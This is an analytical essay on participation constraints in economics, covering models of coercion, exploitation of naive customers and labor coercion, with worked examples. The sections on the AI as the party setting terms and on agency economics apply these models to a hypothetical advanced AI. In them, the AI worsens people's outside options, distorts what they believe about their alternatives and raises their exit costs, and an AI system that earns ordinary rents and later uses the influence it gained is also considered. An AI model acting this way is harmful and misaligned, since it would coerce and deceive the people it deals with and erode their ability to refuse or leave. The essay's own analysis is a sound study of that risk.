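# Participation constraints when an advanced AI controls the weaker party's outside options

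## What a participation constraint guarantees

In contract theory, a participation constraint is the condition that a deal must seem at least as good to the person offered it as what she would get by turning it down. Otherwise, she refuses. Economists include this condition in most models where one side proposes terms and the other accepts or rejects them, whether for a job, a loan or a phone plan. It is also the main reason to find voluntary exchange reassuring, because a person who distrusts a deal can say no and keep what she would have had anyway.

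The participation constraint's guarantee assumes that nobody has interfered with what the weaker party would have if she refused. A landlord, an employer or a dominant platform can sometimes make that alternative worse. An advanced AI might be able to go further, since it could affect people's alternatives, what they know about them and how hard it is to leave. People would still be free to refuse, but refusing would be worth less to them.

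### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*The rules of the game*, a chapter of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, gives the example of Angela, a farmer, and Bruno, who owns the land. Bruno offers Angela 23 bushels of grain for eight hours of work, and she can accept or reject the offer but not negotiate it. She produces 46 bushels in that time, so Bruno keeps the other 23. If she rejects the offer, she leaves and finds work elsewhere, and that alternative is worth exactly as much to her as Bruno's offer.

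The work elsewhere is Angela's *outside option*, meaning what a party gets if it refuses the deal on offer. Its value to her is her *reservation utility*, for which the usual symbol is ū, provided that Bruno has done nothing to change it. Bruno, who sets the terms, is the *stronger party*; Angela, who accepts or refuses, is the *weaker party*. The participation constraint is then an inequality:

value of the deal to the weaker party ≥ ū

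Bruno's offer meets it with nothing to spare. Economists say in this case that the constraint binds: as Krulce (1992), in *Efficiency Wages and Executive Compensation*, puts it, the weaker party receives exactly her reservation utility, whereas under a non-binding constraint she receives more. (Strictly, Angela has no reason to prefer the job to the alternative. The convention is that she accepts when the two are equal, because one extra grain would settle it.)

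A little algebra shows why Bruno stops at 23. CORE Econ writes Angela's utility as v(t) + c, where t is her free time, v(t) is what that time is worth to her in grain, and c is the grain she eats. If Bruno pays a wage w, he needs v(t) + w ≥ ū, and for any given hours he does best with the lowest wage that passes, w = ū − v(t). Call the harvest y(t). His share is then

y(t) − w = y(t) + v(t) − ū

Bruno picks the hours that maximize y(t) + v(t), and ū does not affect that choice. The level of ū determines only how the two of them divide the total, so every bushel by which ū falls goes to Bruno.

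Changing the form of the contract does not help Angela. Suppose Bruno gives up control over her hours and rents her the land instead. He sets the rent at 23 bushels, she chooses to work eight hours, and both end up where they were. She now controls her hours, but her income and her alternative to dealing with him are the same.

### The same constraint with a lower floor

In another version of CORE Econ's story, the law allows Bruno to use force, and Angela's only alternatives to working for him are escape or revolt. She gets 15 bushels and Bruno gets 31. Her hours and the harvest are the same as before, so the amounts are directly comparable.

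| Situation | What refusing means for Angela | Angela gets | Bruno gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela owns the land | there is no offer to refuse | 46 | – |
| Bruno owns it, and the law forbids force | work elsewhere | 23 | 23 |
| Bruno owns it and may use force | escape or revolt | 15 | 31 |

The participation constraint holds and binds in both of the lower rows, so Angela gets exactly what she would get by refusing. The rows differ in her *payoff from refusing*, which is what she would really get after the stronger party has done whatever it can do to her alternatives. The constraint guarantees only that payoff, however it came about, so when the payoff falls from 23 to 15, her income falls with it and the constraint still holds. Both outcomes are also Pareto efficient, which means no change could help one party without hurting the other. An economist who checked only that the deal was acceptable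 and efficient would find nothing wrong with the bottom row.

The floor can also rise. In the same example, CORE Econ calculates that a new law capping the working day at 4.5 hours and setting a minimum wage of 23 bushels improves Angela's fallback by the equivalent of seven bushels. She now does better if she refuses an offer, although her skill at farming and bargaining has not changed.

### Three quantities that most models treat as one

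For many purposes, economists can take the floor as given. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014), a survey of contract models with psychologically realistic people, sets out a typical problem. An employer chooses wages for low, medium and high output, aiming to spend as little as possible while still getting a loss-averse worker to sign and work hard. The participation constraint requires the worker's expected pay, minus her dislike of uncertain wages, to be at least her cost of effort plus u, the utility of her best alternative. The employer's choice of wages affects only the first two terms, and u is fixed outside the model.

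This is reasonable for one small employer among many, who cannot change what the others pay and whose workers know the going wage. Under those conditions a single number can represent three different things, but it no longer can once the stronger party has real influence over the weaker party's situation.

One of them is the *no-interaction baseline*, what a party would have if the other party did not exist. In CORE Econ's example, Angela keeps all 46 bushels when she works the land for herself, with the same 16 hours of free time. If the land would have been open to her without Bruno, then 46 is her no-interaction baseline, and his acceptable offer leaves her with half of it. But another landlord might have fenced the same field, and then her baseline would be closer to 23. Nobody observes the world without the other party, so people who use a no-interaction baseline have to argue for it.

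The next quantity is the weaker party's actual payoff from refusing. It equals ū if the stronger party has left the weaker party's alternatives alone, and it can be lower if the stronger party has interfered with them. In economic models, *coercion*, written g, means costly action by the stronger party that lowers this payoff, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Bruno has a motive to coerce because, as the algebra above shows, he gains a bushel for each bushel he takes off the floor, before subtracting what the reduction cost him.

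The remaining quantity is what the weaker party believes she would get by refusing, and her answer depends on it. Suppose Bruno leaves Angela's alternatives unchanged, so other work is still worth 23 bushels to her, but persuades her that nobody else is hiring and that she would end up with the equivalent of 15. He offers 16, and she accepts because she believes this leaves her one bushel better off. She is actually seven bushels worse off than if she had refused and taken other work.

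In *Coercive Wage Offers*, the philosopher David Zimmerman (1981) gives a courtroom version, in which two prosecutors each charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer to let him plead guilty to something lesser. One prosecutor believes he can prove the trafficking charge. The other knows that his case is weak and that the defendant does not realise how weak, and he brings the charge to frighten him into the plea. The two defendants may well see the same offer and the same frightening alternative, but only the bluffer's defendant has a real payoff from refusing that is much better than it looks. Zimmerman's intuition is that only the bluffer coerces.

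People can also misjudge the other side of the inequality, the value of what they are accepting. A *naive party*, in the sense used below, overvalues the deal because she mispredicts her own behaviour or overlooks part of the contract. A typical example is a borrower who is sure that she will never pay late. A person can easily make this mistake and also misjudge what she is giving up, as Angela did.

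In bargaining, economists call what each side gets if talks fail the *disagreement point*. This may differ from what either side would have had if they had never interacted. Two firms that fail to settle may go to court, and people who fail to reach an agreement with a powerful AI might not be able to return to life as it was before the AI.

### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

Whether a proposal helps or harms its recipient depends on which of these quantities is the baseline. Philosophers met this problem before economists modelled it, mostly because of Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which is about when one person coerces another. His conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* lists them, include that the coercer announces a consequence that makes some action less attractive, that the victim finds the announcement credible, and that she holds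 back from the action partly for that reason. The announcement only has to be credible to the victim, so the payoff that matters here is the one she perceives.

Threats and offers have the same logical form. A robber who says "your money or your life" proposes to do something to you unless you pay. A drug company with a life-saving medicine could use the same words to make an offer. We can tell threats from offers by comparing what happens to the person who refuses with a baseline. If you refuse the robber, you end up worse off than you would normally be, whereas if you refuse a travel agent, you still have no holiday, just as before.

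Nozick then gave a case in which "normally" can be read in two ways, which Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* calls the canonical example. A slave owner beats a man every morning, regardless of what the man does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if, and only if, the man performs a certain task. For illustration, let the beating be worth −10 to the man and the task −4. The statistical baseline is the course of events one would predict, which gives him −10. The proposal lets him improve on that by 6, so by this baseline it is an offer. The moral baseline is the course of events that morality requires, which gives him 0. He ends up 4 below that even if he complies, so by this baseline the proposal is a threat. The participation constraint holds in both cases, because −4 is better than −10.

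Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The enslaved man prefers the world without beatings, so he faces a threat. Nozick applied the same rule to an addict whose supplier demands a disagreeable favour on top of the usual $20. Morality might require the supplier to sell him nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so that is the baseline and the new demand is also a threat.

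Critics thought this gave preference too much weight. Michael Gorr later argued that if preferences settle the hard cases, they ought to settle all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a utility would then be coercing non-payers by cutting them off, because customers would prefer free electricity. Others kept only the moral baseline. Zimmerman objected to that too, arguing that coercion is wrong because it takes away freedom, which an account that starts from prior rights and wrongs misses.

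The statistical baseline has a more practical defect here, which is that the stronger party can move it. Anyone who controls another person's alternatives for long enough also controls what she comes to expect. If a man beats someone every day for a year, beatings become the normal course of events, and each later day without one counts as a kindness by that baseline.

### Exploitation and coercion

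Zimmerman instead asked how the weaker party came to be in such a poor position. In his view, an offer is coercive if the proposer actively prevents the other person from being in a feasible situation that she would strongly prefer. He illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. Owner A kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach and plans to return the next day to offer him a job much worse than any at home. Owner B had no part in the kidnapping, but sees the man's plight and makes him the same offer before A returns. The man is better off accepting either offer than starving. Zimmerman concludes that both owners exploit the man but only A coerces him, because A is the one who worsened his alternatives.

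The prevention can happen long before the offer and without the weaker party's knowledge. If someone quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price, Zimmerman is inclined to call it coercion, but only exploitation if the seller can charge that price because an accident destroyed everyone else's stock. The patient could not tell from the price which had happened.

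Joel Feinberg drew the line elsewhere. He held that a millionaire coerces a poor woman if he offers to pay for her child's life-saving treatment only in return for sex, even though he did nothing to make the child ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement is partly verbal, since the coercion in A's case seems to lie in the kidnapping rather than the job offer. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep Zimmerman's question even if one drops his label, because someone who examined only A's offer would find an exploitative wage but miss the kidnapping.

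Exploitation can benefit both sides. To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the standard case, in which a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The purchase saves her life but leaves her worse off than a fair transaction would. The same entry describes an employer who gains $10 an hour from a worker and pays her $3 because her alternative is subsistence at $2. Together they gain $8 compared with no deal, and the employer takes $7 of it.

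Suppose an employer's actions reduce a worker's outside option from $2 an hour to $1, and the employer then cuts her wage from $3 to $2. She still gains $1 an hour by accepting the job, so the usual measure of her benefit from it is unchanged, even though she earns $1 an hour less.

### The AI as the party that sets terms

The concern here is with an advanced AI in Bruno's position, as the stronger party, and people in Angela's. How much the AI can affect these people's alternatives matters more to the arithmetic than whether it pursues its own ends or those of a company that runs it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes assistants that plan and carry out sequences of actions for their users across many domains, and warns against relationships with such systems that rest on material dependence. A person could rely on such an assistant to learn what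 her other options are, and also have to replace it if she stopped using it.

The stronger party can undermine the floor in three ways. It can worsen the weaker party's alternatives, so that she gets less than ū if she refuses. It can control information, so that she underestimates what she would get by refusing and accepts a deal worse than her true alternatives. Or it can raise her *exit cost*, s, which is what she would lose by leaving a relationship she has already entered, so that she joins on good terms and later stays on bad ones.

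## How models of naive customers preserve the option to refuse

Economists have studied in detail how companies profit from customers who misjudge what they are signing. Kőszegi calls this field exploitative contracting because it covers contracts meant mainly to take advantage of mistakes. The field is a natural place to look for what a very capable AI might do to people who accept its terms, but in its main models a company can harm a naive customer only if she accepts its offer.

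Suppose a service is worth 100 to a buyer, and a company sells it for 100 plus a fee of 40 that she overlooks. She expects to come out at 0, which is also what she would have without the service, so she is just willing to buy. In fact she pays 140 and ends up at −40. If she had refused, she would have had 0. The participation constraint holds, but it applies to what she expects from the deal:

expected value of the deal ≥ ū

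So a naive party who accepts can end up with less than their outside option, ū. Three models of this kind differ in what the customer gets wrong, but in all of them a customer who refuses still gets ū.

### Gyms and credit cards

*Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) summarizes an early model that Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier published in 2004. The customer in this model has present bias, which means she gives extra weight to what happens now, and she underestimates how strong this bias will be later. She expects to go to the gym more often than she will, because the effort comes before the benefit, and to borrow less on her credit card than she will, because the pleasure comes first.

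The company charges a fixed fee plus a price for each use. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that it sets the price per use below cost for goods like gym visits and above cost for goods like credit. For example, suppose a customer expects to visit the gym ten times a month but will go only five times. If the gym cuts the price of a visit by $1, she expects to save $10 a month, so the gym can add $10 to the monthly fee while losing only $5 on visits. A cardholder who expects to borrow $100 but will borrow $500 makes the opposite error. She expects an extra percentage point of interest to cost her $1, but the company collects $5.

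A naive customer's outside option matters only when she decides whether to join. Suppose a gym lets members visit for free, and each visit is worth $10 to her after subtracting the effort of going. If she expects to go ten times a month, the gym can charge her $100 a month, and she expects to break even. If she then goes only five times, she loses $50, when she would have lost nothing by not joining.

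Real gym members seem to behave like this. In *Overestimating Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) used three years of contract and attendance records for 7,978 members of three US health clubs. Members who had chosen a flat fee of over $70 a month went 4.8 times a month on average. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that these members paid more than $17 per expected visit, although the clubs still offered them the option of paying $10 a visit, which would have cost $48 a month for 4.8 visits.

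A flat fee does not prove that a member is naive, though, because the price looks much the same for a member who understands herself. Someone who knows she is lazy might pay in advance so that skipping a visit saves her nothing. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that cheap visits help such a customer to commit, but also help the company to exploit a naive one.

### Customers who differ in how well they know themselves

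A company usually cannot tell which of its customers are naive. Eliaz and Spiegler found that a monopolist can offer a menu of contracts and let customers sort themselves.

In their casino example, a visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After that game, he will be willing to pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino offers him a choice between paying $6 a game and a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99. A visitor who knows he will get hooked chooses to pay $6 a game, because that price will stop him after one. A visitor who doesn't foresee this chooses the promotion, expecting to play only the free game. He then plays all eleven and pays $49.99, although he arrived willing to pay only $6 for one game.

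Most people are somewhere in between. In the general model, a customer believes with probability θ that her tastes will stay as they are, while the company knows that they will change. A customer with θ = 0 understands herself perfectly, and one with θ = 1 is completely naive. Her participation constraint averages over the two futures that she considers possible, both valued by her tastes at signing:

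θ × (net value if her tastes stay the same) + (1 − θ) × (net value if they change) ≥ 0

The zero on the right is what the customer gets if she signs nothing. Eliaz and Spiegler call a contract exploitative if the customer pays more for what she ends up doing than it was worth to her when she signed. A customer who fully foresaw how her tastes would change would refuse such a contract. To get a naive customer to sign, the company has to include a gift that she will receive only if her tastes stay the same, which the company knows will not happen.

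Their credit-card example shows how the gift works. To put numbers into their formulas, suppose a cardholder will spend either 50 or 100 next month. Today, she values spending 50 at 50 and spending 100 at only 75, but next month she will value spending 100 at 100. The company pays 60 cents for each dollar of credit and charges her a total of 40 if she spends 50, or 90 if she spends 100.

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she will stop at 50 and gain 10, and a 40% chance that she will spend 100 and lose 15. These cancel out, so she is just willing to sign. She then spends 100 and loses 15. The company makes 30 from her, compared with 20 from a customer who understands herself and picks a contract that makes overspending too expensive.

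Whether the cardholder is exploited depends on whether we judge by her tastes at signing or by her tastes next month. By next month's tastes she loses nothing, because she gets 100 and pays 90, which is better than the zero that the more careful customer gets. Eliaz and Spiegler judge by her tastes at signing, as economists usually do. By that standard, more naive customers never do better, and the company never earns less from them.

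The customer also has only one chance to refuse, before she signs. After that, the contract binds her even if she regrets it, and the model has no second participation constraint for the later period. This timing matters a lot because the company knows in advance that she will want something different by then.

### A small mistake about a loan

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, apply a similar idea to borrowing and find that even a tiny mistake can be expensive. In their model, a borrower receives an amount c, repays q in the next period and repays r in the one after that. When she signs, the loan is worth

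c − k(q) − k(r)

to her, where k(x) is the burden of repaying x. The burden grows faster than the payment, so she would like to repay in equal parts. But when the first payment comes due, she will count the burden of the later one at only a fraction β of its true size. She believes that this fraction will be higher than it is.

The lender gives a naive borrower two repayment plans. One is cheap and requires full repayment in the first period. The other lets her put off much of the repayment for a large penalty. She signs because she expects to use the cheap plan, but later switches to the expensive one. The participation constraint therefore applies to a plan she never carries out.

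We can work out exactly how far below the floor she ends up. The lender designs the plans so that she is only just willing to switch, which means that the burden of the cheap plan equals k(q) + βk(r). It also lends only just enough for her to sign, so c minus the burden of the cheap plan equals ū. Putting the two together, the loan really leaves her with

ū − (1 − β)k(r)

Her shortfall equals the part of the later burden that she ignores when she postpones it. The formula does not include her belief about β. A borrower who overestimates her self-control very slightly loses as much as one who overestimates it greatly, because in both cases the lender can find a penalty that she wrongly expects to avoid.

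Suppose k(x) = x²/2, with amounts in thousands of dollars, and β = 1/2. A monopoly lender lends the borrower $1,500. She expects to repay about $1,730 all at once, which would leave her as well off as with no loan. Instead, she repays $1,000 and later another $2,000, which leaves her $1,000 worse off than if she had never borrowed.

If lenders compete, the repayment plans stay the same but the loan grows to $3,000, which leaves her $500 better off than with no loan. If she understood herself, she would borrow $2,000, repay it in two equal parts, and end up $1,000 better off than with no loan.

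Competition makes this difference by changing ū. For a monopolist's customer, ū is what she thinks she would have without a loan. When lenders compete, ū is what she thinks a rival's loan is worth, $1,500 in this example. She would actually get $500 from that loan because the rival's contract contains the same trap, so not borrowing is the only alternative she values correctly.

*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* also suggests banning large penalties for postponing small repayments. This helps borrowers who are not too naive. But if lenders cannot tell who is naive, every borrower prefers the market without the ban, because each expects to pay on time and have her loan subsidized by other people's penalties. So people's preference for a contract, or even their opposition to a rule against it, does not show that the contract is good for them.

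### What competition gives back

In a later survey, *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) describe a simpler model that covers many such cases. Each company sets a visible price and an additional price. Naive customers ignore the additional price when they choose but pay it if they buy, so every company sets it as high as it can. But this makes naive customers more valuable, so companies compete for them by cutting their visible prices.

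The service in the earlier example is worth 100 and comes with an overlooked fee of 40. The table shows what happens in different markets if it costs 70 to provide.

| Market | Cost | Visible price | Naive buyer pays in total | She ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 70 | 100 | 140 | −40 |
| Perfect competition | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Competition, half of the buyers avoid the fee | 70 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
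| Competition, visible price cannot go below zero | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Competition, service costs more than it is worth | 120 | 80 | 120 | −20 |

In the second row, the naive buyer does exactly as well as a buyer who understands the whole contract, which Heidhues and Kőszegi call safety in markets. Competition is worth 70 to the naive buyer and 30 to the buyer who understands the contract, because a monopolist could have charged the second buyer only 100 in total.

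The remaining rows show how this safety can fail. When some buyers avoid the fee, companies use the revenue from it to lower the visible price for everyone, so the naive buyers subsidize the careful ones. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of British banks, which typically offered free accounts but charged high overdraft fees. Customers who repeatedly paid those fees had significantly lower incomes than the rest.

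In the fourth row, competition would push the visible price down to −20, leaving the buyer with 80. But a company that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and never used the service. Customers might also suspect a catch and stay away, and their distrust would protect the company's profit. Competition also helps customers less if they have trouble comparing offers or underestimate every part of the price.

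The last row differs because the companies earn nothing extra, yet the buyer still ends up below her floor. She sees a price of 80 for something worth 100 but pays 120, so she would have been better off buying nothing. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite a rough calculation of their own in which such mistaken purchases make up as much as half of the US credit-card market. They call that work provocative and cite a later author who notes that the estimate depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price.

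Older evidence also indicates that competition leaves companies with some of the gain. Lawrence Ausubel found in 1991 that US credit-card issuers earned far more than other banking businesses, although many issuers competed. Their interest rates hardly moved even when their cost of funds changed a lot. Ausubel suggested that some borrowers choose a card without expecting to borrow on it, which would explain why issuers had little reason to cut the rate.

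A customer who refuses gets 0 in every row of the table. Competition changes how much of the gain from her mistake a company can keep, but she can always avoid the mistake's consequences by not signing.

### An accounting of the loss

This is no longer true once the stronger party can also affect what happens to people who refuse. To keep track of the different losses, it helps to separate them. The accounting that follows is this reference's own and does not come from the literature. It applies when the stronger party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that the weaker party is only just willing to accept:

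loss at signing = g + m + e

Here, g is how much the stronger party has lowered her real payoff from refusing, m is how much she underestimates the payoff that remains, and e is how much she overestimates the deal. The loss is ū minus what the deal really gives her.

Suppose a naive customer would get ū = 100 by refusing if the stronger party left her alternatives alone. The stronger party worsens them by 30, so she would actually get 70. She underestimates this by 10 and thinks she would get 60, so the stronger party offers her a deal that looks worth 60. She overestimates the deal by 20, so it is actually worth 40. If she signs, she ends up 60 below ū, compared with 30 below if she refuses.

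If the deal seems better to her than refusing, we subtract the gain she expects. Angela, the farmer who wrongly believed that nobody else was hiring, had m = 8 and expected to gain one bushel, so she lost seven. When the landowner could use force, her loss of eight bushels was all g, and she had made no mistake.

An exit cost, s, matters after the customer has joined. Suppose leaving would now cost her 15. She still thinks her alternatives are worth 60, so leaving seems worth 45, and she will accept any terms that seem at least that good. If she still overestimates the deal by 20, the stronger party can cut the deal's real value to 25.

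That last step assumes that she learns nothing from experience. If she finds out what the contract is really worth, the stronger party has to leave her with at least 45 to keep her. If she also finds out that her alternatives are worth 70, it has to leave her with 55, which is more than she got when she signed. So an exit cost does the most damage to people who stay mistaken about these values.

If she had understood both the contract and her alternatives before signing, she would have held out for 70 and recovered half of her loss. Information could not have recovered the other 30, which is g, because she loses it whether or not she signs.

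The three models above contain only e. Heidhues and Kőszegi also survey work on companies that change how customers see rivals' products, for example by confusing customers or drawing their attention away from other offers. This is a form of m when it makes the alternatives look worse than they are, but the alternatives themselves stay as good as they were. The g that the stronger party would choose depends on what g costs, while m depends on who controls information about the alternatives, and s depends on what people have to give up when they leave.

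### Does agency economics reassure us about AI?

Economists have written much more about the reverse situation, in which someone (the *principal*) hires an agent whose work she cannot fully observe. Because the agent can hide some of what it knows and does, it may earn an *agency rent*, which is pay beyond what was needed to get it to take the job.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to answer Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had warned that AI systems might get better at pursuing easily measured goals, and that people would gradually lose control of society's direction. Hanson took this to mean that agency problems would grow so fast with the AI's ability that people would be worse off overall. He thought it more plausible that they would grow roughly in proportion to the value the AI produced, so that both sides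 would gain.

Hanson mainly argued that the literature has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Its models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, yet the rents in those models still tend to be limited. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom, and argued that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing a more capable adviser. AI might still be special in some way, but he thought those who claim so should have to show it.

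Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the literature offers little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. They asked Christiano, who said he was not predicting unusually high rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents for a long time and only later use the influence they had bought, a possibility that agency models do not cover.

Carlier and Davidson also argued that the models leave out what worries people about AI. Almost all assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas many accounts of AI risk involve an AI that does something nobody had thought of. They searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and asked several contract theorists, but found only two such models. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts, and small changes in the assumptions can completely change their results. Still, they thought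 new models could help estimate how much AI agents would earn.

Hanson answered that this sort of complaint applies to any theory in any field, since every theory rests on unprovable assumptions and its conclusions often depend on them. He added that ordinary employers are also unaware of much that their employees could do. He thought economists would have had every reason to model this if it mattered a great deal.

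Hanson's answer works fairly well against the general complaint that the models are fragile, but less well against the complaint about unawareness, which gives a reason to expect one assumption to fail for AI in particular. If a model assumes that the principal knows all of the agent's options, we cannot use it to estimate how likely she is to miss a dangerous one. This objection weakens Hanson's evidence, but it does not show that AI agents would be worse for the people who hire them.

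Both sides of this exchange treat the human as the one who hires, which is a more basic difficulty for the question of what refusal is worth. Hanson defines an agent as "someone you pay to assist you". In such a model, the participation constraint applies to the AI and specifies how much the human must offer for the AI to take the job. If the human doesn't like the arrangement, she can hire someone else or do without, and modelers have no reason to consider whether the AI has made those alternatives worse.

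Hanson's young monarch is in a comfortable position, with a kingdom and a pool of advisers to choose from. Suppose instead that one adviser already runs the treasury and can scare off the other candidates. The child can still dismiss him, but that would leave the kingdom with an empty treasury and nobody to run it, so the adviser can demand much more for staying. A more capable adviser would probably also be better at worsening the child's alternatives.

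## When the stronger party pays to make refusal worse

The young monarch's adviser would have to work to scare off every rival candidate, and most other ways of worsening someone's alternatives also take effort. How far a stronger party goes should therefore depend on the effort or expense coercion requires and what the party gains from it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, modeled this choice for an employer who can threaten workers. As far as they knew, theirs was the first such model in which the employer chooses how much to lower the worker's payoff from refusing.

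### The employer's choice and the worker's

The employer moves first, choosing a level of coercion, g, and offering the worker a contract at the same time. Coercion costs him ηχ(g). The function χ rises ever more steeply, so each extra unit of coercion costs more than the last. The factor η scales this cost and depends on laws, institutions and technology.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "guns" to mean many kinds of coercion. An employer can hire guards to stop workers escaping, take away their identity documents, or cultivate politicians and courts that will side with him.

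The worker then accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she gets ū − g and the employer gets nothing. We can think of g as the harm he does to her before she escapes to her outside option, which is worth ū.

If she accepts, she chooses an effort level a between 0 and 1, which equals the probability that her project succeeds. Effort costs her c(a). A success is worth V to the employer (the product's price times the amount produced), and a failure is worth nothing. He can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard she tried, so he promises a wage w for success and threatens a punishment p for failure. Punishing her costs him nothing, but he cannot fine her because she has no money.

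Her participation constraint is the usual one, except for the last term:

aw − (1 − a)p − c(a) ≥ ū − g

A worker suffers p if she takes the job and fails, whereas g applies if she turns the job down. Because the employer sets terms that she accepts, he never carries out the threat behind g, and an observer would see no one suffer for refusing. He still has to pay for the threat, because one he couldn't carry out wouldn't change her mind.

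Economists had already studied p on its own. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, showed that an employer can rationally threaten pain and that the pain falls on people with bad alternatives. He used this to explain why employers beat children but not adults during the industrial revolution. But his model fixes reservation utility, so any contract a worker accepts must give her at least that much on average, even after counting the whippings. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that Chwe described forcing someone to work as changing her reservation utility, but then assumed that the employer couldn't change it.

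Models of mistreated workers still commonly treat the worker's outside option as fixed. For example, *Analyzing Wage Theft in Day Labor Markets via Principal Agent Models* (2024) uses Acemoglu and Wolitzky's assumptions about the cost of effort, but a worker who rejects the job gets her ordinary outside option.

### Why more effort means more coercion

To get effort a, the employer has to make success better than failure by enough to justify the last bit of effort. If c′(a) is the cost of slightly more effort, this means

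w + p = c′(a)

He also leaves her no better off than if she had refused, so the participation constraint binds. Replacing p with c′(a) − w then gives the wage:

w = ū − g + c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a)

For any given effort, an extra unit of coercion therefore reduces the wage by one unit. The employer pays that wage only when the project succeeds, which happens with probability a, so on average he saves a. The extra unit costs him ηχ′(g). He adds coercion until the cost and the saving are equal:

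χ′(g) = a/η

If an employer pays a worker only when she succeeds, cutting her wage by a dollar saves him 90 cents on average if she succeeds 90% of the time, but only 30 cents if she succeeds 30% of the time. So an employer who gets more effort also gains more from coercion. Coercion also lets him pay less for each success, which makes him want more of them.

This explains most of the model's predictions. If the product sells for more or the worker produces more, the employer wants more effort and coerces more. If coercion becomes more expensive, he uses less of it and gets less effort.

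Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that an employer threatens a worker less when she has better alternatives (a higher ū), even though he has more to overcome. Her alternatives make each success more expensive for him, so he settles for less effort from her. He then pays the wage less often, so using threats to lower it saves him less.

### A worked example

Suppose that a success is worth 3, the worker's outside option is worth 0.2, the cost of effort is c(a) = −ln(1 − a) − a, and χ(g) = g²/2. The employer's best choices then satisfy

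g = a/η

a/(1 − a) − ln(1 − a) = 3 − ū + g

as long as the wage is above zero. The table gives the solution for different costs of coercion, rounded to two decimal places. In the last row the wage has reached zero, so the formula for g no longer applies, and the numbers come from solving the employer's problem with no wage.

| Cost of coercion | Effort | Coercion g | Wage for success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff | Total |
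|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coercion possible | 0.64 | 0 | 1.22 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| η = 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.50 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| η = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 0.08 | −1.29 | 1.62 | 0.33 |
| η = 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.63 | 0 | −2.43 | 2.39 | −0.04 |

The first row resembles Chwe's model. The worker faces a punishment of 0.56 if she fails, but her wage makes up for it, so she still gets the full 0.20. In the second row, the employer can also punish refusal. Her effort rises from 0.64 to 0.70, and her payoff falls to −0.50. She would have been better off never meeting him, but once they have met, refusing would also leave her with −0.50.

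She loses 0.70 and the employer gains only 0.22. Coercion costs him 0.24, and her expected punishment rises by 0.29. Her extra effort offsets a little of this, because it adds 0.06 more to output than it costs her.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined payoff of employer and worker. At any given level of effort, it leaves the worker worse off by g whether she succeeds or fails, because it lowers her wage for success and raises her punishment for failure. The employer gains g only when she succeeds, and he has to pay for the coercion. The change in effort can't make up the difference. Without coercion, the worker gets ū whatever effort the employer asks for, so the effort that is best for him also maximizes their combined payoff.

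Coercion can even reduce net output, which is output minus the cost of the worker's effort. In this example, effort beyond 0.75 costs the worker more than it adds to output. At η = 0.1 she works at 0.91, and net output is 1.22, compared with 1.54 when coercion is impossible. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that effort always becomes excessive in this sense if coercion is cheap enough. So hard work by coerced people is not evidence that coercion is efficient.

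A worker's wage can also rise while she becomes worse off. Suppose η = 1 and a success is now worth 4 instead of 3. The worker's wage rises from 0.70 to 0.86, but her payoff falls from −0.50 to −0.56, because the employer coerces her more and gets more effort out of her. Workers at more productive companies do better in most models of free labor but worse here, so a coerced worker has a reason not to get better at her job. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that she might even sabotage the employer's equipment, and that she has extra reason to learn skills useful elsewhere.

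When a success is again worth 3, raising her outside option from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces coercion from 0.70 to 0.67 and raises her payoff from −0.50 to −0.17. Her gain of 0.33 is slightly more than the 0.30 improvement in her outside option.

This result fails when coercion is very cheap. At η = 0.1, the same improvement in her outside option raises coercion from 2.63 to 2.85, and she gains only 0.08. The employer already pays her nothing, so he can't save on wages by coercing her more. He uses coercion to make her accept hard, unpaid work, and he needs more of it when her outside option is better. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not mention this exception, and their general result would rule it out, but it follows from solving the example directly. It matters here because an advanced AI might be able to coerce cheaply.

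### Leaving one coercive employer for another

So far ū has been a fixed number. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also work out where it comes from when there are many coercive employers. A worker who leaves one of them meets another with probability r (they write it as γ). Otherwise she gets away to free work, which is worth ũ. The next coercive employer will also leave her no better off than if she refused him, so meeting him is worth ū − G, where G is the average level of coercion. Therefore

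ū = r(ū − G) + (1 − r)ũ

which simplifies to

ū = ũ − [r/(1 − r)]G

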